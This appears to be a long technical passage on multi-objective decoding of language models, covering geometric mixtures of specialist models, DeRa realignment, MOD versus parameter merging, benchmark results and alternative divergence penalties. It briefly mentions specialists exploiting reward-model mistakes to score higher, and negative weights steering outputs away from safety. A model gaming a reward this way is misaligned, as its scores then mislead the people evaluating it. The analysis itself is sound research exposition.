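When the coefficients don't sum to 1, the reference model stays in the formula, and omitting it can change which answer is most probable. Suppose the user in the worked example wants the sum R_1 + R_2 instead of the average. Both coefficients are 1, so the exponent on π_ref is −1 and the rule is π_1 π_2 / π_ref. This gives (0.263, 0.316, 0.421), the same result as tilting the reference model by both rewards at once. Without the division, the product is (0.424, 0.305, 0.271), which makes A the most probable answer when it should be the least probable. The plain product counts the reference model twice, just as multiplying two forecasters' probabilities counts their shared prior twice.

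The sum of the coefficients sets the strength of the rewards relative to the penalty. With α_i = s w_i, where the weights w_i sum to 1, multiplying the reward by s has the same effect as dividing β by s. The sum R_1 + R_2 at β = 1 therefore has the same optimum as the equal-weight average at β = 0.5. If the coefficients sum to less than 1, the penalty is stronger than it was when the specialists were trained, and the mixture includes a positive share of the reference model.

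### Negative coefficients

A negative coefficient stands for a reward the user wants to be low. With one specialist and α = −1, the formula becomes π_ref²/π_i, which is the optimum for −R_i. In the two-answer prompt, it changes the probability of A from 0.731 to 0.269. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has to train a model on −R_i, because the specialist for R_i already contains the same information. They use pairs of weights such as 2 and −1, which sum to 1, so the reference model drops out of the formula. In the worked example, these weights represent the reward 2R_1 − R_2, and π_1²/π_2 gives (0.286, 0.686, 0.029), which nearly eliminates C.

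The algebra is the same for positive and negative exponents, but errors in the models matter more when an exponent is negative. The specialist's probability is then in the denominator, so a tiny value raises the response's probability in the mixture instead of vetoing it. If specialist 2 mistakenly gave B a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.188, the mixture would give B a probability above 0.99. An exact specialist never makes this error, because its log-ratio follows the reward.

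### Unequal penalty strengths

Developers often train specialists with different penalties. If specialist i had penalty strength β_i, its reward is β_i times its log-ratio, plus a constant. Substituting this into the optimum for R_w at a target strength β gives

π_w(y) ∝ π_ref(y) Π_i [π_i(y)/π_ref(y)]^(w_i β_i/β)

So specialist i gets the exponent w_i β_i/β instead of w_i, and the reference model gets 1 minus the sum of these exponents. If the user accepts a target strength of β = Σ_i w_i β_i, the weighted average of the specialists' strengths, the specialists' exponents sum to 1 and the reference model cancels.

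Suppose specialist 2 of the worked example had been trained with β_2 = 0.5. It would have moved further from the reference model, to (0.125, 0.075, 0.8). The equal-weight optimum at β = 1 would then require exponents of 0.5 on specialist 1, 0.25 on specialist 2 and 0.25 on the reference model, and would still be (0.378, 0.320, 0.302). Mixing the specialists half and half would instead give (0.290, 0.246, 0.464), the optimum for ½R_1 + R_2, which counts the second reward twice as much as the first. In general, a specialist trained with a weaker penalty has more influence than its weight suggests.

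Published models rarely come with a reliable value for the penalty strength β. When Hamidieh and colleagues fit coefficients from data without knowing β, the coefficients absorb it. Training recipes that discard the scale of the reward are a harder case in their experiments. One example is DPO on pairs ranked by the reward, because a ranking shows which response is better but not by how much. Such a recipe moves every model about equally far from the reference model, whatever the reward.

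A model trained directly on a mixed reward also moves that far from the reference model, but the average of several specialists' log-ratios does not, because unrelated log-ratios partly cancel. The average of two unrelated log-ratios of equal size is only about 0.71 times as large as each one. Hamidieh and colleagues compensate by multiplying the combined log-ratio by a factor, 1.41 in this case, that restores its typical size. This changes the size of the step away from the reference model but not the balance between the rewards.

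### Decoding-time realignment: the case of one reward

The general formula is already useful with a single specialist. If α_1 = λ, it becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) π_1(y)^λ

which is the model that training with penalty strength β/λ would have produced. At λ = 0 this is the reference model, at λ = 1 it is the aligned model, and values above 1 imitate a weaker penalty than the one in training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* applies this formula token by token and calls the method DeRa. Its purpose is to avoid sweeps. Developers don't know in advance which penalty strength will work best, and the usual way to find out is to train a model at each candidate value.

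The experiments directly test whether the formula predicts the results of training by comparing DeRa with models that the researchers retrained at the corresponding strengths. The cleanest test uses a reward with a known formula. A small model, T5-small, writes summaries, and each summary loses one point if its length is outside the range of 40 to 50. The researchers trained it once with PPO at β = 0.1. As λ varied, DeRa earned about the same reward as the retrained models and produced a similar distribution of lengths. With both DeRa and the retrained models, the summaries got worse as the length reward rose, because a text of the right length need not be a good summary.

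A second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward model that the researchers trained on human preferences. They trained one T5-Large model at β = 0.1 and then varied λ from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 judged pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. DeRa indicated that β = 0.1 was too strong and that weaker penalties would win more comparisons, and the retrained models confirmed this. For a model trained with DPO, DeRa indicated that the penalty should be stronger.

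DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates even for λ above 1. But as λ increased, they differed more and more in how often they gave a higher average log-probability to the summary that humans preferred. Similar win rates only show that the texts are about equally good, so they are weaker evidence that two models have the same distribution.

Large values of λ also damage the text. A PaLM 2 model was asked to turn lists of arguments about student debt into prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 it added a claim about low-income borrowers, at λ = 2 it kept to the given arguments, and at λ = 5 it copied them word for word with stray characters in between. These are single examples, but the formula suggests why this happens. At λ = 5 the exponent on the reference model is −4. Suppose an odd token has probability 0.0001 under the reference model and 0.002 under the aligned one,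 while a sensible token has probability 0.6 under both. The odd token then scores 0.0001 × 20^5 = 320 and the sensible one 0.6, although the aligned model itself would almost never choose the odd token. A ratio of 20 between two such small probabilities may be only training noise, but raising it to the fifth power makes it large enough to determine which token is chosen.

Zephyr-7b is a public chat model that its developers aligned at β = 0.1. When researchers varied λ from 0 to 2, they found that the original strength was already close to the best on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The score stayed near its peak at λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 0.2, and the researchers guessed that a stronger penalty might preserve more of the reference model's skill at mathematics. They retrained at β = 0.2, and the new model did better on mathematics problems while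 scoring 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. Because DeRa doubles the computation needed for decoding, its researchers suggest in particular using it to search for promising values and then retraining only at those.

The same method works for image generators. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies it to diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many steps, and uses a geometric mixture of the aligned and reference models at each step. *DeRaDiff* reports precise control over alignment strength after a single training run. Hamidieh and colleagues also extend the formula for several rewards to diffusion models. The ideal denoiser is then the weighted average of the specialists' denoisers plus a correction from the normaliser. They approximate it by leaving out the correction.

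### The conditions behind the result

The weighted product Π_i π_i^(w_i), with weights that sum to 1, is the exact optimum for the user's reward if all of the following conditions hold.

1. The specialists share one reference model. If each started from its own, the reference models would not cancel, and the user would have to divide each specialist by its own starting point.
2. The user knows the penalty strengths, which must be equal for the exponents to be the plain weights w_i. If only the ratios between them are known, the exponents w_i β_i / Σ_j w_j β_j still give an exact optimum, but at an unknown overall strength.
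3. The penalty is reverse KL divergence. Its logarithm is what turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities, and other penalties lead to other formulas.
4. Each specialist is the exact optimum for its reward, and the optimisation covers every possible distribution over responses. Real training searches only among the distributions that one network can represent, and it stops before reaching the best of them, so the product is optimal for the implicit rewards instead of the intended ones.
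5. The user's reward is a linear combination of the specialists' rewards. A user who wants to maximise the lower of two rewards for each response has no such combination. Hamidieh and colleagues note that linearity is sufficient but not necessary, because the formula can also succeed when only the log-ratio of the target model is a weighted sum of the specialists' log-ratios.
6. The normalisation runs over whole responses. A practical decoder normalises at every token, which generally gives a different distribution.

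## The multi-objective decoding algorithm and its results

The weighted product Π_i π_i^(w_i) is a distribution over complete responses, and there are far too many to score them all. Multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2024, searches for a high-scoring response one token at a time. Its inputs are the prompt, the specialists, the user's weights, a maximum length and the number of beams (partial responses the search keeps at each step). It doesn't need the reference model, which cancels out when the penalty is reverse KL divergence and the weights sum to 1.

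### Building a response

With one beam, the search is greedy and each step goes as follows.

1. The decoder computes the weighted sum of the specialists' log-probabilities for every token, as in the garden-waste table.
2. It appends the token with the highest sum. All the specialists read the extended text at the next step, including those that rated the token low.
3. It stops when the chosen token is the end marker or the text reaches the maximum length.

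The decoder never has to compute the local normaliser, since dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which one is highest.

With several beams, the decoder extends each partial response by every possible token and scores each extension by its total weighted log-probability over all tokens so far. It keeps the best few, sets finished responses aside, and returns the finished response with the highest total. This can give a different result from greedy decoding. At equal weights, the first step of the garden-waste example gave "Check" a score of 0.300 and "Usually" 0.245, so a greedy decoder picks "Check". Suppose that after "Check" the two specialists give the best next token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, while after "Usually" they both give one token 0.8 (these numbers are invented too). The scores after two tokens are 0.300 × 0.490 = 0.147 and 0.245 × 0.8 = 0.196. A decoder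 with two beams therefore ranks "Usually" first, while the greedy decoder has discarded it.

These totals have to stay unnormalised, because dividing by the local normaliser at every step would remove the penalty for passing through a point where the specialists disagree. Shi and colleagues used a single beam in their experiments with PPO and DPO specialists.

### The theorem behind the search

Shi and colleagues restate the user's goal as finding the response most probable under the reference model among those whose weighted reward R_w reaches some threshold C. They justify returning the highest-scoring response by proving that the response with the largest weighted product solves this problem for some value of C.

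The proof starts from the weighted product, which equals π_ref(y) exp(R_w(y)/β) up to a constant factor and so rises with both the reference probability and the reward. Let y′ be the response with the largest product and set C to its reward. If some other response had a reward of at least C and a higher reference probability, its product would be larger than that of y′, contradicting the choice of y′.

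The user can't choose C, which is the reward of the highest-scoring response. The proof also uses only the fact that the score increases with both π_ref(y) and R_w(y), so it would also work for π_ref(y) exp(5R_w(y)/β), with a different threshold. The theorem therefore justifies how the method balances the objectives, but not how strongly it weights the rewards against the penalty. It also concerns the best of all complete responses, which a greedy search may miss.

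The penalised objective justifies this response more directly. A model that always answers y gets reward R_w(y), and its KL divergence from the reference model is −log π_ref(y). Its score is R_w(y) + β log π_ref(y), which is β times the logarithm of the same product, π_ref(y) exp(R_w(y)/β). So a model that can give only one answer to the prompt scores highest by giving the response that MOD searches for.

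### One response instead of a sample

The most probable answer under the optimal model can be quite unlike a typical sample from it. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, the equal-weight rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0.35 and 0.69, and the optimal probabilities are 0.378, 0.320 and 0.302. An exact search always returns A, although A has the lowest reward. The threshold in the theorem is then 0, so all three answers meet it and the search returns the most probable one under the reference model. Sampling from the optimal model would return C 30% of the time and give an average reward of 0.32. At β = 0.5, C becomes the most probable answer and the threshold rises to 0.69, which only C meets.

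Shi and colleagues note that they can't measure MOD's KL divergence from the reference model directly, as earlier work did, because MOD doesn't give them a policy to sample from. Without that measurement the evidence is incomplete, since any method can gain reward by moving further from the reference model. They print example responses to show that the text doesn't stray far, but this is a much weaker check.

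The reward models are imperfect. In the PPO experiments, the reward models that trained the specialists also score the output, so a specialist that has learned to exploit a reward model's mistake will score higher for it. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reports that they agree with human judgements on 73% and 74% of test pairs.

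Sampling would avoid the problem of measuring divergence. The MOD baseline in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) samples each token from the softmax of the weighted logits. Each response then has a definite probability, but under the token-level mixture rather than the optimal policy.

### Merging parameters instead of predictions

The main rival to MOD also starts from finished specialists. Parameter merging, as in the method known as rewarded soups, averages the networks themselves:

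θ = Σ_i w_i θ_i

where θ_i is the list of all the parameters of specialist i. The result is one network, which costs no more to run than an ordinary model, whereas MOD has to run every specialist for every token. Merging requires specialists with the same architecture and the same starting point, because otherwise the 5,000th parameter of one network has nothing to do with the 5,000th parameter of another. MOD requires only a shared tokenizer.

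Merging gives the optimum for the user's reward only if the optimal model's parameters are a weighted average of the specialists' parameters. Shi and colleagues prove that this condition can fail. Their counterexample for reverse KL divergence has three possible responses, a reference model that gives each a probability of 1/3, β = 1, and three rewards that each pay 1 for a different response. The network has two layers. In each layer, specialist i has a 1 in the position for response i and zeros elsewhere, so the logit of response i is 1 × 1 = 1 and the other two logits are 0. Merging with weights λ_i puts λ_i in position i of both layers, so the logits become λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3².

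A user with weights 0, 1/3 and 2/3 needs logits of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, or the same numbers plus a constant. MOD gets exactly these by averaging the logits, while merging gives 0, 1/9 and 4/9. Other merging weights don't work either, because the squares of the second and third weights would have to be at least 1/3 and 2/3. Those two weights would then sum to at least 1.39, but merging weights must sum to 1.

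In this example, however, the merged model falls only 0.005 short of the optimum on the penalised objective. It gives the three responses probabilities of 0.272, 0.304 and 0.424, while the optimal probabilities are 0.230, 0.321 and 0.448. The theorem proves that merging has no general guarantee, but it does not show that merging does much worse on real networks.

A second demonstration uses a symmetry in attention layers. Each layer multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys, so flipping the sign of both leaves the output unchanged, but averaging a flipped network with an unflipped one cancels much of both matrices. Shi and colleagues trained two T5-Large models to answer questions, one for relevance and one for factuality. MOD and merging performed about equally well. When the researchers flipped the signs in the last two layers of one model, merging fell noticeably behind, but MOD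 did not because it uses only the models' outputs. The flip is artificial, since specialists trained from the same model with only small changes to its weights are unlikely to end up with opposite signs.

In one case, the two methods are identical. Suppose the specialists differ only in their last layer and this layer is linear. For a given text, all of them then compute the same vector h before the last layer, and specialist i's logits are W_i h. Since

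Σ_i w_i (W_i h) = (Σ_i w_i W_i) h

averaging the logits, as MOD does, gives the same result as averaging the matrices. The two methods can therefore differ only to the extent that training has changed the earlier layers.

### Specialists trained on rewards

Shi and colleagues first tested MOD on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on this task to get the reference model, then used PPO to train one specialist for summary quality and one for faithfulness to the post. They measured both average rewards on 2,000 test prompts for eleven weightings, in steps of 0.1. The points that no other point beats on both rewards form the Pareto frontier, and a method is better if its frontier lies further out.

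MOD's frontier lay mostly above those of merging and multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF), which uses PPO to train a new model on the weighted reward for each weighting. This is odd because training directly on the weighted reward is supposed to produce the ideal model. Either PPO stopped short of the optimum or MOD's summaries moved further from the reference model, and we can't tell which from a plot of rewards.

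The second task was acting as a helpful assistant, again with Llama-2 7B and PPO. The three rewards were helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and a classifier that separates jokes from other text provided the humour reward. MOD's frontier was clearly better than merging's for each pair of rewards, but worse than MORLHF's for harmlessness and humour.

Shi and colleagues also combined all three specialists, which produced the paper's headline result. At equal weights, MOD had a weighted reward of 0.44, 12.8% higher than merging's 0.39. The table gives the weighted rewards at all ten weightings. Its last column applies the same weights to the scores that the paper reports for each specialist on its own.

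| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | MOD | Merging | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 (humour) |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 (harmlessness) |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.05 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 (humour) |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.93 (harmlessness) |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 (humour) |
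| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 (humour) |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.70 (humour) |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 (helpfulness) |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 (helpfulness) |

MOD beats merging at seven of the ten weightings. The percentage improvement means little, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the models unchanged but shrink the improvement from 12.8% to 3.6%. At all ten weightings, merging scores higher on helpfulness and MOD scores higher on harmlessness and humour. The three weightings where merging wins all put at least 0.4 on helpfulness.

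At every weighting, at least one specialist alone beats both methods. At equal weights, using only the humour specialist would give 0.66. This is consistent with the theory, which guarantees the highest reward minus penalty rather than the highest reward. In the example with three answers, specialist 2 alone has an average equal-weight reward of 0.41 and the optimal mixture only 0.32, but the mixture scores higher once the penalty is subtracted. A blend tends to stay closer to the reference model than the specialists do, because the specialists' log-ratios partly cancel. Whether MOD would beat the single specialists on the penalised objective in this experiment depends on divergences that nobody measured.

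At equal weights, MOD is more balanced than the humour specialist. It scores 0.15 on helpfulness, 0.50 on harmlessness and 0.67 on humour, while the specialist scores −0.11, 0.45 and 1.64. Many users would prefer MOD's scores even though their weighted sum is lower. For those users, the weighted sum doesn't fully describe what they want.

For a third task, safety alignment, Shi and colleagues used an Alpaca 7B model as the reference and trained two specialists with DPO, one on judgements of which answer was better and the other on judgements of which was safer. With reverse KL divergence as the penalty, MOD generally did better than merging and slightly worse than MODPO, a variant of DPO that needs a new training run for each weighting. Experiments with negative weights showed that MOD can also use a safety-trained specialist to steer responses away from safety.

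For the last task, the researchers deliberately undertrained the specialists, stopping after three epochs. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people rated on several attributes, and trained three specialists with DPO for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. A reward model then graded responses to 200 prompts on five attributes, including correctness and coherence, which had no specialist. Averaged over the five, MOD with equal weights scored 59.5, merging scored 57.8, and the specialists scored 59.0, 58.5 and 57.0.

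MOD also beat every specialist on every attribute, including the one that specialist was trained for. On the specialists' own attributes, however, the margins are below one point, and 200 prompts is a small sample. If the advantage is real, it is plausibly because the three undertrained models make different errors, which partly cancel in the average. Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on how much MOD can lose when the specialists are only close to optimal.

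### Combining three Tülu models

The most ambitious experiment combined three models that had not been trained for this purpose. CodeTülu-2-7B is a coding model trained on example answers. Tülu-2-HH-13B was trained with DPO on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and Tülu-2-Ultra-13B was trained with DPO on a broad set of ratings of answer quality. The benchmarks are BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM (school mathematics problems), Toxigen (how often the model produces toxic text, so lower is better) and Codex@1 (the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt). The weights are in the order coding, HH, Ultra.

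| Model or weights | Codex@1 | GSM | BBH | Toxigen (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model alone | 41.68 | 33 | 49.1 | 5 |
| HH model alone | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| Ultra model alone | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| MOD 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 48.5 | 55.74 | 0.01 |
| MOD 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 49 | 55 | 0.63 |
| MOD 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 44 | 52.96 | 0.58 |

Shi and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the blend improves on the coding model by 7.9% on BBH, 33.3% on GSM and 8.3% on Codex@1, and cuts Toxigen from 5 to 0.58. But the coding model scores 33 on GSM, by far the lowest of the three. The blend scores 44, and both 13B models do better, with the Ultra model reaching 49.5. The HH model is also less toxic than the blend. The blend beats all three models only on BBH and coding.

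At equal weights, Codex@1 is 21.95, the lowest in the table and below the score of any of the three models alone. When the researchers combined only the coding and HH models at equal weights, Codex@1 was 36.59, between the two models' own scores. The three-model score may be lower because a single wrong token can make a program fail, and the two models that are weaker at coding, with a combined weight of 0.67, can together override the coding model's choice of token where it matters.

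The gain on BBH is the most robust result. No single model reaches 50, but all three blends score between 53 and 56, and the equal blend of the coding and HH models scores 56.39. Coding scores also rise steadily with the weight on the coding model. Shi and colleagues say they did not pick the three weightings carefully, so a search could probably find better ones. The search would need test scores, however, because the individual models' results don't predict that equal weights will harm coding.

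The theory barely applies to this experiment. A 7B model and a 13B model can't have started from the same network, so their reference models don't cancel. Shi and colleagues treat the coding model's fine-tuning as if it had maximised some hidden reward, but the reference models still differ, so the blend isn't the optimum for any stated reward. The experiment is best understood as a test of whether multiplying the probabilities of unrelated models is useful in practice, and the results are mixed.

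### MOD as a baseline for later methods

Later papers have used MOD as a baseline, which gives a check on its advantage over merging by researchers with no stake in it. Two of these papers come from the same group. *Bone Soups* (2025) is the earlier one, and *Merge and Guide* extends it. Both use Llama-2 7B and reward models like those of Shi and colleagues, and both summarise a frontier by its hypervolume, the size of the region of reward combinations that some point on the frontier beats. These are the hypervolumes in *Merge and Guide*:

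| Method | Helpful vs harmless | Helpful vs humour | Faithful vs summary quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 6.220 | 8.224 | 2.020 |
| Parameter merging | 6.053 | 8.538 | 2.048 |
| MORLHF (retraining) | 5.841 | 8.386 | 2.032 |
| Bone Soup | 6.873 | 9.457 | 2.563 |
| Best Merge and Guide variant | 7.175 | 10.952 | 2.724 |

MOD beats merging on one of the three tasks here, and on two of three in *Bone Soups*. The two differ by less than 4% in all six comparisons. So the clear advantage that Shi and colleagues reported for MOD on every pair of assistant rewards has not held up, and merging takes much less compute to run. MORLHF is also close to both, though its frontiers have only five or six points, compared with ten or eleven for MOD, and having fewer points tends to lower the hypervolume.

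MOD also does at least as well as merging on the controllability score, which is the share of pairs of weightings for which every reward moves in the same direction as its weight. MOD scores 1.00 in five of the six comparisons and 0.98 in the other, while merging falls to 0.84 in one and 0.91 in another. A user who raises an objective's weight in MOD can therefore be fairly confident that its reward will rise.

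Bone Soup does better than both by training each specialist on a mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward, for example 0.7R_1 + 0.3R_2 for one model and 0.3R_1 + 0.7R_2 for the other. To serve a user who wants only R_1, it merges the two models with coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75, because 1.75 × 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.3 = 1 and the R_2 terms cancel. Xie and colleagues found that PPO was more stable with mixed rewards. When they trained a model on factuality alone, its divergence from the reference model rose faster and training stopped early, and the models trained on mixed rewards ended up more factual.

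This finding is evidence against using single-reward specialists, but not against combining models at decoding time. The coefficients 1.75 and −0.75 sum to 1, so the weighted product would be just as valid for these models as for ordinary specialists, and MOD could combine them too.

The comparison also isn't quite even. Bone Soup moves its merged model 10% to 50% further from the reference model, and the researchers tune the amount on validation data. *Merge and Guide* adds value models that steer the merged model during decoding, and tunes their strength as well. MOD's weights always sum to 1 in these tests, which fixes its distance from the reference model. Some of the gap may therefore come from moving further from the reference model instead of from a better trade-off. A fairer comparison would let MOD's weights sum to more than 1, such as 1.3.

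In *LLMdoctor*, Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026) apply the product rule differently, multiplying the next-token probabilities of a large frozen model by those of small guidance models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each raised to an adjustable power. They report that their frontier dominates those of other methods at every setting, but they show this in a graph, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

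## Penalties other than reverse KL divergence

The weighted product is optimal for specialists trained with a reverse KL penalty. Specialists trained with a different penalty need a different combination rule, and deriving that rule shows how much of MOD's simplicity depends on reverse KL.

### A family of penalties

An f-divergence measures the distance between a trained model and its reference model through the ratio of their probabilities:

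I_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so identical models have a divergence of zero. Setting f(x) = x log x gives reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), and f(x) = −log x gives forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π). The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average. The α-divergences range continuously from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

The penalty determines how much probability the model gives to responses with low rewards. Under reverse KL, a response's probability shrinks exponentially as its reward falls. Under forward KL, the probability shrinks much more slowly, because it equals βπ_ref(y)/(λ − R(y)), where λ is a constant above the highest reward. In the two-answer prompt, where A earns 1 and B earns 0, the best model at β = 0.25 gives B a probability of 0.02 under reverse KL and 0.11 under forward KL.

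*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, ICLR 2024) extends DPO to this family. Its method, f-DPO, replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with f′, the derivative of f. According to Shi and colleagues, the case for such penalties is empirical, and proponents claim that they produce more varied text and a lower expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability a model gives a response and its true probability.

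### The general optimum

For a fixed prompt, the objective is Σ_y π(y) R(y) − β I_f(π‖π_ref), and the probabilities must sum to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the score, so R(y) − β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value λ for every response. Solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ

With reverse KL, f′(x) = log x + 1, and this is the familiar result that the reward is β times the log-ratio plus a constant. For any other f, we can read the reward back from a specialist in the same way, using f′ instead of the logarithm. Substituting the specialists' rewards into the user's weighted reward and solving for the optimal model gives

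π_w(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) − Z )

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse function of f′, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. So the rule transforms each specialist's ratio with f′, averages the results, subtracts a constant, and transforms back. Shi and colleagues give the closed forms below, where r_i = π_ref(y)/π_i(y) and Z has a different value in each row.

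| Penalty | f′(x) | Exact optimum | Simplified score, without Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log x + 1 | e^(−Z) Π π_i^(w_i) | Π π_i^(w_i) |
| Forward KL | −1/x | π_ref / (Z + Σ w_i r_i) | 1 / Σ (w_i/π_i) |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(2x/(1+x)) | π_ref / (e^Z Π (1+r_i)^(w_i) − 1) | π_ref / (Π (1+r_i)^(w_i) − 1) |
| α-divergence | (1 − x^(−α))/α | π_ref / (αZ + Σ w_i r_i^α)^(1/α) | 1 / (Σ w_i π_i^(−α))^(1/α) |

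(For the α-divergence, they print f itself with the wrong sign, but the derivative and the closed forms are consistent.)

The simplified forward-KL score is the weighted harmonic mean of the specialists' probabilities, which gives a low probability from one specialist a stronger veto than the geometric mean does. With equal weights on the two weather forecasts, (0.6, 0.399, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.399, 0.6), the first outcome scores 1/(0.5/0.6 + 0.5/0.001) = 0.002, the last scores the same, and the middle one scores 0.399. After renormalising, the middle outcome has probability 0.99, compared with 0.89 under the geometric rule. Lowering a specialist's weight does little to soften this veto. If a specialist with weight 0.1 gives a token probability 0.001, the token's harmonic score can't exceed 0.01, while the same specialist would contribute a factor of 0.50 to a geometric mean.

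### Why reverse KL is easier to decode

In the reverse-KL row, the reference model cancels and Z only scales the product, so MOD can ignore both. In the other exact formulas, Z appears inside the expression next to r_i, and both Z and the reference model matter.

For a short list of answers, one can find Z by bisection, since the total probability falls steadily as Z rises. For complete responses this is impractical, so MOD leaves Z out. The earlier example with three answers shows the effect. Let π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), β = 1, and keep the same rewards, but train the specialists with forward KL. They are then (0.377, 0.473, 0.151) and (0.285, 0.171, 0.544). For a user with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the two rules give:

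| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 0.344 | 0.241 | 0.415 |
| Simplified rule, renormalised | 0.373 | 0.257 | 0.370 |

The optimal model's most probable answer is C, but the simplified rule picks A. The exact probability is 1/(Σ w_i/π_i + Z/π_ref), and the simplified rule drops the Z/π_ref term, leaving the weighted harmonic mean of the π_i. Z is about −0.17 here, so the term raises an answer's probability, and it is largest in magnitude for answers that are unlikely under the reference model. Dropping it therefore favours answers that are likely under the reference model.

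The theorem behind MOD still covers the simplified score, because that score increases with both the reference probability and the weighted reward. As the theorem guarantees, A is the most probable answer under the reference model among those that reach a certain weighted reward, but that threshold is only 0, while C has a weighted reward of 0.97. Reverse KL is the only penalty for which the response with the highest score is also the most probable one under the optimal model.

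One way to avoid Z is to change the penalty when combining. The equation for R(y) recovers the rewards of specialists trained with any suitable penalty, and the user can then apply a reverse KL penalty to their weighted sum:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( Σ_i w_i f′(π_i(y)/π_ref(y)) )

The normaliser is again a plain factor, but the decoder must also run the reference model. In the example this gives (0.358, 0.264, 0.378), so C is again the most probable answer. The result is optimal for a different objective from the one used in training, which may or may not matter to the user.

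The second complication is that these scores depend on the whole text so far. In the reverse-KL rule, the probabilities of the earlier tokens form one common factor for all the candidates for the next token, and a greedy decoder can ignore it. The harmonic mean has no such common factor. If P_i is the probability that specialist i gave to the text so far and q_i is its probability for the next token, the score is

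1 / Σ_i w_i/(P_i q_i)

This is proportional to a harmonic mean of the next-token probabilities with weights proportional to w_i/P_i, so a specialist counts for more if it assigned the text so far a low probability. In the garden-waste example, the helpfulness specialist gave "Check" a probability of 0.18 and the harmlessness specialist gave it 0.50. After that one token, equal weights effectively become 0.74 for helpfulness and 0.26 for harmlessness.

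Over a long response, the weights can become very uneven. If the specialists' total log-probabilities for the text differ by 5, the weights are 148 to 1, and the decoder follows the specialist with the lower total almost exclusively until the gap narrows. With an α-divergence, the effective weights are w_i P_i^(−α), so the same gap gives 12 to 1 at α = 0.5 and 4.5 to 1 at α = 0.3. At α = 0, the weights stay fixed, as in ordinary MOD.

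Negative weights are also a problem. With weights of 2 and −1, the simplified forward-KL score is 1/(2/π_1 − 1/π_2), which is negative whenever π_2 is less than half of π_1. The inference code that Shi and colleagues print takes the logarithm of each weight for forward KL and α-divergences, so it can't handle negative weights. The exact optimum for the reward 2R_1 − R_2 still exists, but finding it requires Z.

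For Jensen–Shannon specialists, the same code replaces the Jensen–Shannon formula with the geometric mixture to avoid numerical problems, on the grounds that the two are inherently similar. They are similar for responses to which the specialists assign much lower probability than the reference model does. Every r_i is then large, the 1s in the formula hardly matter, and the score is close to the geometric mean. If the specialists assign a response much higher probability, every r_i is close to zero and the score approaches the harmonic mean, so the approximation is least accurate for the responses whose probability training raised most. The formula also loses numerical precision for these responses, because it subtracts 1 from a number barely above 1.

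### Penalties that erase reward information

All of this requires recovering the rewards from the specialists, which only works if f is a barrier function, meaning that f′(x) falls to minus infinity as x approaches zero. The penalty for removing the last bit of probability from a response then outweighs any gain in reward, so every response keeps some probability. The response's reward can be recovered from the size of that probability.

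Total variation, where f(x) = |x − 1|/2, and the chi-squared divergence, where f(x) = (x − 1)², are not barrier functions. The slope of the chi-squared penalty at zero is only −2, so the specialist assigns zero probability to a response with a low enough reward. We can then infer only that the reward was below some limit.

Shi and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an example that has four possible answers. One specialist's reward is 1 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 2, and the other's is −1 and 1. Both rewards are ½ for one of answers 3 and 4, and 0 for the other. Without a penalty, the first specialist always gives answer 1 and the second always gives answer 2. A user who weights the two rewards equally should get the answer with reward ½, since answers 1 and 2 both average 0. But the specialists behave the same whether that is answer 3 or answer 4, so a decoder that uses only their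 outputs cannot determine which one to give.

The same failure occurs with a chi-squared penalty if β is small. When the reference model gives each of the four answers a probability of 0.25, the optimum puts all its probability on one answer if that answer's reward exceeds every other by at least 8β. At β = 0.05 this threshold is 0.4. The gap between rewards of 1 and ½ is 0.5, so the specialists are again identical in both cases. A total variation penalty has the same effect when the gap exceeds β.

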